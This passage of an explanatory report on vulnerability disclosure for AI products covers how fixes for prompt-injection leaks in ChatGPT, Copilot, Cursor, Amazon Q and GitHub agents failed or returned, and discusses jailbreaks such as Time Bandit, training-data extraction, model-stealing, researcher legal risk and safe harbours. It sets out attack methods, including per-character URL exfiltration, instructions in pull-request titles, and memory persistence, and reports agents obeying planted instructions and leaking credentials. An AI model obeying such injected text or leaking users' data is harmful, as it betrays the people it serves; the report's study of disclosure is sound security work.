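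However, an attacker could still supply complete addresses in advance. Radware prepared one for each letter and digit, then told ChatGPT to open them in the order that spelled out the private data. ChatGPT never altered an address, so it leaked the data one character at a time without breaking OpenAI's rule. Radware named this variant ZombieAgent.

OpenAI had received a warning about this gap from Schwartzman, who in 2024 had used several complete addresses to get around a similar rule in ChatGPT. Bugcrowd had closed his report as not applicable.

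ZombieAgent could also do more than ShadowLeak. Radware demonstrated data theft from Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub accounts connected to ChatGPT. An attacker could also store instructions in ChatGPT's memory to keep collecting the user's conversations after the first attack. Radware also found a way to spread the attack to more victims.

OpenAI patched ZombieAgent in December 2025, according to OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). This time it stopped the agent from opening links that came from emails unless they appeared in a public index, as Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports. The new rule checks where an address comes from, which is much closer to the real problem than checking whether the model has changed it. But it doesn't stop the agent from following instructions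 in a stranger's email.

### Why fixes fail to hold

A programmer can usually find the line that causes an ordinary bug and check that the corrected version works. Developers can't yet remove the cause of prompt injection, so they restrict what the model can do after an injection succeeds. These restrictions don't stop dangerous actions that the developer failed to list.

OpenAI tried to separate dangerous text from private data. When ChatGPT looked up a web page, a second model called SearchGPT read it without access to the user's memories. Tenable's *HackedGPT* notes that this should have protected users even if a page contained malicious instructions. But ChatGPT read SearchGPT's answers, and when Tenable's researchers got SearchGPT to include instructions in one, ChatGPT followed them.

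Training a model to refuse suspicious requests helps, but an attacker can often get past the refusal by changing the request slightly. Amazon Q refused to contact websites that security testers commonly use, but it contacted Rehberger's own website. Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer* reports that Claude Code behaved the same way. The models had probably learned to recognise the usual test sites more than the danger of the requests.

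Flaws can also reappear after a fix. Cursor could leak data through images inside diagrams, and its developers released a fix in version 1.3 in July 2025. In October, GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) reported that versions 1.6 and earlier could leak data through images in the same kind of diagram. Cursor's developers fixed this in version 1.7, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-61589*. Either the first fix missed a way to insert an image or a later change undid that fix.

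New products can also bring back an old flaw. OpenAI first heard about the image leak in ChatGPT in April 2023. Three years later, PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* showed that a malicious email could make an OpenAI agent send the contents of other emails to an attacker through an image. OpenAI fixed the flaw after PromptArmor reported it, a better result than Rehberger got in 2023. But an engineer could have tested for this leak before release.

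Conventional bugs can also take several attempts to fix. According to BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise*, OpenAI issued a first fix within a week for a vulnerability that let attackers run commands through Codex, then kept adding fixes until the end of January 2026. The developers could eventually fix that vulnerability completely, but with prompt injection they can only keep reducing what an attacker gains.

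Some companies have fixed more than the specific flaw that was exposed. After the leak through an expired domain, Salesforce first corrected its list of trusted domains. Willison reports that it then stopped its agent from producing links to any untrusted domain. The second fix covers links as well as the images used in the original attack, so it should last longer.

Willison doubts that protection inside the model will be enough. In August 2026, he imagined a project whose setup instructions tell a coding agent to install a malicious package that looks ordinary. He wasn't sure how any automatic mode could protect against that, and said he wanted to find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

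### EchoLeak

Even a well-resourced company may need a long time to fix a serious flaw. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, the no-click email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 for the Copilot flaw. Anthropic took 11 days to fix the Claude Code leak, which scored 7.1, so a high score does not guarantee a fast repair.

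Microsoft first tried to block the routes the attack used in each affected app. Those attempts failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and gave attackers so many routes, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*.

Adir Gruss of Aim Security, which found EchoLeak, told Fortune (2025) that five months was "on the (very) high side" for fixing such a problem. He also said Aim waited for a complete fix before publishing, in the hope that other vendors with similar vulnerabilities "will wake up".

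Keeping EchoLeak secret protected Copilot's customers while the attack still worked, and Microsoft said nobody had used it against them. But other vendors could not learn from it for five months unless somebody told them privately. The fix did not make Copilot's data safe from similar attacks, since Varonis later found SearchLeak in the enterprise version.

### Fixes without a notice

Customers often hear nothing when a company fixes a vulnerability in an AI product. For hosted services, the usual argument is that customers don't need to know, because the company updates its own servers and everyone gets the fix at once without installing anything. OpenAI's policy of generally not assigning CVEs to server-side problems is broadly based on this argument.

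That argument is reasonable for updates, but customers may still need to find out whether an attacker took anything, replace a stolen password, or reconsider connecting their email to the service. ShadowLeak left no trace on customers' own systems, so only OpenAI could have told them about the theft. A public record also helps researchers notice when an old flaw returns, as they could with the flaw in Cursor's diagrams.

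Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE even though customers did not have to do anything, so a company can publish a notice about a hosted product if it wants to. One drawback is that announcing an incomplete fix encourages people to look for what it missed. This can help when researchers do the looking, as when Ayoub Fathi found gaps in OpenAI's 2023 repair, but attackers also read these notices.

The argument for silence is much weaker for software on customers' own machines. On 5 July 2025, Rehberger reported a leak in Amazon Q, a code editor extension with more than a million downloads. He had trouble finding the right channel. Amazon's developers referred him from email to HackerOne, where Amazon's AI products were not yet in scope. After the leak was fixed, he could not tell which version contained the fix, and Amazon did not seem to plan a notice or a CVE.

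AWS, Amazon's cloud business, eventually published a bulletin. It quotes the titles of Rehberger's posts, so his publicity probably helped prompt it. AWS told customers what they needed to know, that version 1.24.0 of a component called Language Server, released on 29 July, fixed the leak. But it said the commands could leak "metadata", whereas Rehberger's demonstration read a line from a file that developers use to store secret keys.

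OpenAI follows a clearer rule for the software it distributes. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a Codex vulnerability reported on 2 June 2026. OpenAI released an update with a CVE, and the public advisory followed on 10 September, 100 days after the report.

Three of the largest developers paid researchers who reported a group of attacks on agents that work with GitHub, then kept quiet about the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet about the flaws*. In Anthropic's case, a researcher named Guan put instructions in the title of a proposed code change. Claude followed them and posted secret credentials in its review of the change. Anthropic paid Guan $100, according to ThreatCluster's *Agents hooked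 into GitHub can steal creds*.

Guan pointed out that an attacker could then change the title back to something like "fix typo" and delete Claude's message. The project's maintainers would have little reason to replace the stolen credentials unless somebody told them about the flaw.

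## When do researchers go public, and what protects them?

Researchers usually go public after a fix, at a disclosure deadline, or when they give up on getting a reply from the developer, though a few publish immediately. Researchers' main legal protection is the developer's promise not to sue, which usually covers conventional security research but often excludes tests of what a model will output.

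### Arguments over publishing an unfixed flaw

Publishing an unfixed flaw lets users protect themselves. If a company reads that its AI assistant can leak emails, it can disconnect the assistant from its mailboxes the same day. Publicity also gives the developer a reason to act. OpenAI reopened PromptArmor's rejected report about its log viewer only after PromptArmor published an article.

The main argument against publishing is that attackers learn about the flaw before a patch exists. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. With AI products, this group could be large because using a published prompt may require only copying and pasting it. Many ordinary users will never see the published warning.

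A researcher can also publish only part of a finding, as Johann Rehberger did when he left the exact prompt out of his August 2025 post on ChatGPT. The post warned users and brought OpenAI some bad publicity, but attackers still had to work out the prompt themselves.

### Do the rules for software suit AI?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared misuse, so it at first released the model only in part, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Its critics also borrowed their arguments from computer security, saying that malicious people could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

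Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were too quick to treat AI like software. Publishing a software vulnerability often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the vulnerability on their own, so publishing it helps them less.

Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

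Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble locks more than software, which can be patched. They gave the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People rely on voices to recognise each other, and a software patch can't change that. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than it helped in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

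Their argument doesn't transfer directly to flaws in AI products, because they were writing about people who use AI research to harm others. But they also ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" or could be removed by a superficial change, and prompt injection seems to be baked in. By this reasoning, publishing a new prompt injection gives attackers a method without giving the developer a patch to install.

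Their framework also contains a good reply. They see a stronger case for publishing when someone can apply a fix centrally, and a chatbot runs on its developer's servers, so one change can protect every user at once. The case is also stronger when attackers would probably find the flaw anyway, and finding a prompt injection requires no special equipment. Finally, a developer can often prevent the damage without removing the cause, as Microsoft and Anthropic did in 2023 when they stopped their chatbots from automatically loading images from untrusted servers.

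The software rules therefore seem to fit data leaks in hosted products fairly well. They fit universal jailbreaks for biological weapons much worse, because the possible harm is far greater and the developer may have no lasting fix.

### Bargury's objection

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, posted on 29 April 2025, the security researcher Michael Bargury argues that private reports make little sense for a problem nobody can fix. If a developer blocks one prompt, somebody finds another, often on the same day, so calling the flaw "fixed" gives customers a false sense of security.

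Bargury would treat prompt injections like malware. People who discover a new virus share it as soon as possible so that everyone can look out for it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft as a vulnerability in Windows. He thinks customers need to see vivid examples of what can go wrong before they can decide how much power to give an agent. He also thinks private reports should be about an agent's architecture, not a specific prompt.

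The comparison with malware has a weakness. Bargury himself notes that defenders publish the malware's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a file without letting anyone run it. A fingerprint of a prompt would be almost useless because an attacker can reword the prompt, so a researcher who wants to share the prompt has to publish the attack itself.

His distinction between prompts and architecture is more convincing. A Markdown image leak would still deserve a private report, since a programmer can change which images the app loads, but another wording that gets past a filter would not. Most reports contain both a prompt and a design problem, because a researcher needs a working prompt to prove that the design is unsafe, but the researcher can publish the design problem and withhold the prompt.

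### Two groups that told the developers first

On 11 July 2023, a member of a research team noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt repeated a word. By 31 July, the team had realised that some of the output was copied word for word from the model's training data. It sometimes included real people's email addresses and phone numbers. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data for about $200.

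The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the customary 90 days. Several other people had already found the same odd behaviour independently in early August, and at least one had posted about it on Twitter, but they did not realise that the model was repeating its training data.

By the time the paper came out, OpenAI had started rejecting prompts that repeated a single token many times. The team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, warned that a filter like this blocks one exploit but leaves the vulnerability in place, because the model has still memorised the data. The protection also seems to have been uneven, since the attack apparently still worked when a reporter for The Decoder tried it on a copy of the model in Microsoft's cloud (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*).

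The warning about filters soon proved correct. Engineers at Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its own products, had been studying similar behaviour since April 2023 and had assumed the strange output was hallucination. After reading the paper, they found they could get around the filter by repeating a sequence of two tokens. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how this method extracted training data from GPT-4 as well as the older GPT-3.5.

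Dropbox emailed OpenAI on 24 January 2024. OpenAI asked Dropbox to wait 90 days before publishing, but it had widened its filter by 29 January and let Dropbox publish on 19 March. This is good evidence for publishing, because the earlier paper helped Dropbox recognise what it had found and led it to a gap that OpenAI closed within five days. The gap also shows how little the first filter had achieved.

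In the second case, the researchers asked permission before they attacked. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how to copy the last layer of a language model using only its public programming interface.

The method relies on simple algebra. In its final step, a model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a fixed table of weights to get a score for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. In one version of Meta's Llama, for example, *h* is 4,096 and *l* is 32,000. Because each set of scores depends on only *h* numbers, once an attacker has collected *h* independent sets, every new set is a combination of those. The number of independent sets therefore reveals *h*, the model's width. The scores also reveal the table of weights, apart from a mathematical transformation that the attacker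 can't undo.

The team copied the whole table from two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that doing the same to a version of GPT-3.5 would cost less than $2,000.

OpenAI gave the team advance permission to test five models and confirmed the widths they calculated. The team deleted the stolen data. They published the widths of the models OpenAI had already retired but withheld those of the GPT-3.5 models at the company's request. They also sent advance copies of the paper to every company the attack might affect.

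OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. The attack cost about a tenth as much when a user could adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see the resulting probabilities in the same request, so the team's suggestions included forbidding that combination. Removing the adjustment would have been simpler, but researchers and developers use it to control what a model writes.

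The team justified publishing by arguing that "This vulnerability exists whether or not we report on it". Another group had discovered it at about the same time, which suggests that attackers could have too. Shevlane and Dafoe would accept only part of this argument. They agree that it matters how likely attackers are to find a flaw on their own, but they reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish it. They think a researcher should instead ask what the whole field ought to do.

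Both disclosures went smoothly, but most of the people involved worked at Google DeepMind, and one of Carlini's co-authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI might not have given a student the same permission to steal part of a model.

### Deadlines and immediate posts

Other researchers give the developer much less time. Brave, a browser maker, found that an attacker could hide instructions in an image as faint blue text on a yellow background. Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant, would read the text from a screenshot and could follow it. According to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, Brave notified Perplexity on 2 October 2025 that it would publish, and published on 21 October, 19 days later. Brave's browser competes with Comet, so Brave had a commercial reason as well as a security reason to publicise the problem.

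Deadlines cause disputes even when both companies have plenty of engineers. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes one between Google and Microsoft in 2015, after Google published a vulnerability because of its rigid 90-day rule.

Some people go public without contacting the developer. Riley Goodside posted his examples of prompt injection on Twitter in September 2022, and the people who noticed ChatGPT's odd repetition in August 2023 shared it as a curiosity.

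People who find jailbreaks have little reason to wait before publishing them, because the main public bounties don't pay for jailbreaks. Posting one on social media gets them immediate attention, and they probably lose no reward by doing so. This does little harm if the jailbreak makes a chatbot swear, but it is much harder to defend if the same text produces instructions for a weapon.

### What AI companies do with other companies' flaws

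AI developers also find vulnerabilities in software they didn't write, and then have to decide when to publish. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced a policy for this in June 2025. The September version, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), says the company does not "commit to strict publication timelines".

OpenAI normally publishes a vulnerability only with the consent of the company or volunteers who maintain the software. But it may publish without consent if attackers are already using the vulnerability, if the maintainers don't respond, are unlikely to act or have not been diligent, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public.

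OpenAI gives itself more freedom when reporting flaws to others than its early bounty rules gave people who reported flaws to it. Under its policy, it generally won't take part in bug bounties, may use a different channel from the one the recipient prefers, and decides for itself whether the recipient has been diligent. Tenable could easily have justified publishing under that policy after OpenAI didn't answer its messages in early 2025.

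A flexible date is reasonable in some ways, because AI tools can find vulnerabilities faster than a few volunteers can fix them, and a strict deadline would punish them for being short of time. But without a date, a maintainer can't plan, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is giving the maintainer more time or has forgotten about the vulnerability.

Anthropic sets disclosure deadlines for vulnerabilities that its models find, with several exceptions. From January 2027, it will aim for a 7-day deadline if attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, and a maintainer who is making progress towards a fix can ask for 14 more days under the normal deadline. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch comes out before publishing the full technical details.

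A published deadline at least lets others check whether the company keeps it. In June 2026, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted ten findings in Anthropic's public register that Anthropic had not disclosed within the 90-day limit then in force. Another 168 were due to reach that limit within the next 30 days. Nobody could make a similar count for OpenAI.

### What a researcher risks by reporting

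A developer may publicly accuse a researcher of making things up. The security company SquareX said that Perplexity's Comet browser contained a hidden interface that let its built-in extensions run commands on a user's computer. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* reports that SquareX notified Perplexity on 4 November 2025, received no reply and published on 19 November. Perplexity called the report "entirely false" and part of a growing problem of "fake security research", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*.

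The two companies disagree about most of what happened. SecurityWeek reports that Perplexity said the demonstration needed significant human help and that Comet asks users to confirm such commands. Perplexity also said it could not open SquareX's report and got no answer when it asked for access. SquareX says Perplexity released an unannounced update after publication that disabled the interface. If so, "entirely false" was an exaggeration, although the update doesn't prove the attack was as easy as SquareX claimed. Perplexity does not appear to have threatened to sue.

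Companies can also close a researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the rules of seven AI developers and found that terms of service commonly prohibited jailbreaks and other attempts to get around safety measures. Companies write these terms to deter criminals, but the terms also apply to someone who tries a jailbreak in order to report it.

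Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most accounts. Their paper keeps most of these cases anonymous, so they are hard to check.

The paper describes only one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper who had found what he and Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult because the company also blocks credit cards and email addresses. Midjourney's terms warned that if users deliberately infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

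Fear of a ban can affect research even if no ban follows. Longpre and colleagues, and others in the field, described choosing milder subjects or sharing results only with people they knew well because they were unsure how a company would react. These accounts probably understate the problem, since they don't include anyone who decided not to do the research.

Researchers may also find it hard to know in advance what the rules forbid. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'* reported that, shortly after Nasr and colleagues published, ChatGPT began warning people who asked it to repeat a word forever that they might be breaking its rules. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* found no explicit ban on such requests in the written terms. The warning may only have been a standard message attached to the new filter, but a researcher who saw it could reasonably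 have worried about losing access.

Researchers who break a company's confidentiality rules also risk losing its promise not to sue. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), for example, bans threats to disclose a vulnerability "in an irresponsible manner" but doesn't define the phrase.

A researcher who sends Anthropic a report with a 90-day deadline therefore can't be certain how the company will interpret it. Anthropic probably wouldn't object to the deadline itself, because the same policy asks reporters to mention any plans to publish. Someone who tests the model has a bigger problem, because the policy excludes adversarial testing of models from its scope. A person who emails Anthropic about a jailbreak, as the company invites people to do, may not be covered by its legal promise.

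### Computer-misuse and copyright law

Two American laws could turn a dispute about terms of service into a lawsuit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. It is unclear how this applies to a jailbreak, because the person has an account and permission to type questions. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Some violations of either law are crimes.

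In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The department defined this as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", so it may not cover testing whether a chatbot gives racist answers. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher.

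When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking, as Longpre and colleagues describe. The newspaper was gathering evidence for a lawsuit, not reporting a flaw, so we can infer little from the case about how OpenAI would treat a security researcher. But Nasr and colleagues, like the newspaper, got ChatGPT to reproduce text from its training data, and OpenAI worked with them, so a researcher might reasonably wonder which reaction to expect.

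Researchers asked the US Copyright Office to exempt research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems from section 1201, the anti-hacking provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The exemption would have covered tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The office, which considers exemptions every three years, refused the request on 25 October 2024.

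Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, accepted that the subject was important but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. She attributed the harms researchers described to companies' control of their own platforms, not to section 1201. *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions* (Ritti, 2024) reports that the office called the law "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies". Suzy Wilson, an official there, told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgement on the research itself (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

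The refusal is less damaging than it sounds. Perlmutter was probably right about the main obstacle, because an exemption from copyright law would not have stopped Midjourney from closing Southen's account. But a court might not agree with her reasoning if a company sued a researcher under section 1201.

### Safe harbour for AI research

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI companies make two voluntary promises to protect researchers. The first, a legal safe harbour, would commit a company not to sue anyone who followed its disclosure rules in good faith, and to waive any terms of service that forbade the research. The second, a technical safe harbour, would commit it to make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, to explain and review any suspension, and to restore accounts closed by mistake.

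In return, researchers would report vulnerabilities promptly, stop if they came across other people's data, and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection would cover any model output that a company's usage policy forbids, as well as conventional security bugs.

A criminal caught making a model write malware could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on what people did rather than who they were. A criminal who never reported anything would not qualify. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but a company has to decide what to do about a suspicious account while the person is still using it. They therefore suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

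They also want somebody other than the company to have the final word on good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that Cohere also allowed deliberate stress tests of its models, though without an explicit legal promise, while other companies' protections covered only traditional security problems. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that few companies actively protected outside research on AI. Most of the policies that mention AI include some form of safe harbour, but a clause that protects someone who finds a web bug may not protect someone who tests a model.

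No company can protect a researcher from every risk. Generating certain images is a crime in some countries, whatever the reason, and only a government can change that.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard version of the legal promise (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if somebody else makes a claim. The company can also display a banner on its HackerOne page. The announcement does not mention account suspensions, which Longpre and colleagues had considered important enough for a separate promise.

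It is unclear which AI developers have adopted HackerOne's safe harbour. HackerOne named none at the launch. Its press release lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to adopt the safe harbour separately, and that field is blank in a HackerOne record of Anthropic's bounty rules from May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

HackerOne's older safe harbour for conventional security research, from 2022, gives a rough idea of how quickly companies might sign up. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), an unofficial count from May, found that 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account (29%) had it.

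Even widespread adoption would leave gaps, because each company's promise applies only to AI systems it owns or controls. A researcher who tests Claude inside the code editor Cursor would need one promise from Anthropic and another from Cursor's developer.

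## Who coordinates when several companies are affected or the developer does not answer?

No organisation is responsible for making sure that a report of an AI flaw reaches every affected company. CERT/CC comes closest, since it can find a contact at a company that ignored a researcher, pass one report to several companies and publish a note even if they don't reply, but it can't make them fix the flaw. In July 2026, researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool for sending one report to many recipients, but so far it delivers reports to only a few organisations.

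### Why one flaw can need many reports

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher might want to report such a flaw to a dozen organisations, and that filling in all their forms could take a day or more.

A flaw can also lie in a model that one company trains and many others build into their products. Lauren McIlvenny works at the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs CERT/CC. In the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she explains that people who notice a problem in one system don't check whether other vendors' products have the same weakness.

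The company that receives the report could warn the others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even those whose models could plausibly have the same flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share such information, but outsiders can't tell how much they use the arrangement.

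Confidentiality agreements can also stop the researcher from warning other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's private jailbreak programmes don't clearly allow participants to tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Both writers have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

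Anthropic offers more generous terms in its unpaid programme for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5. The programme accepts reports from anyone, requires no confidentiality agreement and explicitly lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model within days of launch because of the model's hacking abilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this pressure explains why Anthropic's terms for biological and chemical jailbreaks remain much stricter.

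### Time Bandit

In November 2024, the freelance researcher David Kuszmar found a ChatGPT jailbreak that became known as Time Bandit. ChatGPT could lose track of the year, and if a user kept the conversation in a past century, it would answer prompts it normally refused, including requests for malware.

Kuszmar tried to contact OpenAI, which referred him to Bugcrowd. He thought the information was too sensitive to give to a third party, according to a copy on Digitpatrox of his interview with the news site BleepingComputer. Bugcrowd might not have helped much, because OpenAI's bounty program excluded jailbreaks. He then tried the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other agencies, also without success.

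BleepingComputer's attempt to contact OpenAI also failed, according to heise online's *"Timebandit" gap turns AI into a willing malware assistant*. Kuszmar finally submitted the jailbreak through VINCE, CERT/CC's online system for coordinating reports. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published its note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), 45 days later, on 30 January.

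CERT/CC staff reproduced the jailbreak several times. ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its usage policies, then answered it anyway. In the note, an OpenAI spokesperson thanks the reporter for disclosing the findings.

CERT/CC got a response after a researcher and a journalist had both failed to get one. The earlier failures are harder to assess because we know of them mainly from Kuszmar and BleepingComputer. But CISA sponsors CERT/CC's notes, so someone at CISA could have referred Kuszmar to CERT/CC immediately.

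It is less clear how much OpenAI fixed. The note describes the vulnerability as mitigated, but SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics* reports that BleepingComputer found the jailbreak still worked on the morning of publication. heise online adds that the jailbreak required a few extra tricks. Both accounts could be true, since a mitigation may not stop an attack completely, but someone who read only the note would probably have concluded that the problem was over.

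### Two jailbreaks on many services

Three months later, CERT/CC published a note about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from many companies. Kuszmar had found one, called Inception, which used one fictional scenario inside another. Jacob Liddle had found the other, which began by asking a chatbot how it should not reply to a request.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services that the Inception jailbreak affected, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Liddle's jailbreak affected the same services except Meta AI. Almost identical wording worked on all of them, and CERT/CC took this as a sign that many AI systems share a weakness.

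| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days until publication on 25 April | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Considers this a "traditional jailbreak attack" |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | Unknown | No entry |

The note says that various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But its list contains a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, and doesn't identify any company that made a change. Some vendors may have replied privately. The note names Copilot as affected but leaves Microsoft off the list, so readers can't tell when Microsoft learned of the problem or whether CERT/CC told it.

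DeepSeek replied on 27 March that the report did not show an "architectural-level vulnerability". The example in the report apparently included what looked like DeepSeek's system prompt and internal parameters, and the company said its model had made these up. It promised to keep improving the model's protections.

DeepSeek had a reasonable case, because most bounties also exclude jailbreaks and an invented system prompt reveals nothing secret. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks alone as low severity, although it warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get help with weapons, phishing or malware.

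However, CERT/CC's public list gives DeepSeek's status for one of the jailbreaks as "Not Affected", while the main text names DeepSeek among the affected services. DeepSeek had disputed what to call the problem but had not disputed that its safeguards failed. A customer who checked only the status could easily conclude that DeepSeek's chatbot had resisted the attack.

These notes did more than CERT/CC's 2020 note on machine learning, which named no vendors. They identified products, credited the researchers and put dates on the public record. But CERT/CC had more success with Trojan Source, which had a specific cause that programmers could block. With jailbreaks, CERT/CC could deliver the report but had no remedy to offer, and each company decided for itself what counted as a fix.

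### Jailbreaks too dangerous to publish

A researcher whose report goes unanswered can usually threaten to publish. That threat is much weaker for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with chemical weapons, because no responsible person would publish it.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed such a jailbreak to xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, at the address the company gives for problems with its models. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, xAI sent only an automatic response.

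They also tried Google's feedback tools. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but can't describe the method behind a jailbreak that works across many questions or track what happens to the feedback. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples of it.

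The two writers suggest that fear of lawsuits may give companies a reason to ignore reports, since a record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. This is possible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence, which could also be the result of nobody checking the mailbox.

One proposal is a clearinghouse independent of the developers. It would accept reports year-round and grade them by a published standard. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could discuss it publicly. Developers would fund rewards for researchers, and the clearinghouse would publish how long each developer took to fix problems.

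A clearinghouse could act as an outside grader and settle some disputes that developers now decide for themselves. The hard part would be handling the material safely, because a collection of working jailbreaks for many companies' models would be a valuable target. Its staff would also need to know enough biology or chemistry to judge the models' answers, and it would depend on the cooperation of the companies whose repair times it published.

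### The OLMo trial

Anyone who coordinates reports of AI flaws has to decide what counts as good evidence. The largest public trial of this took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The trial tested ideas from *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, in which Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee called for a version of coordinated disclosure that also covers flaws that don't involve an attacker.

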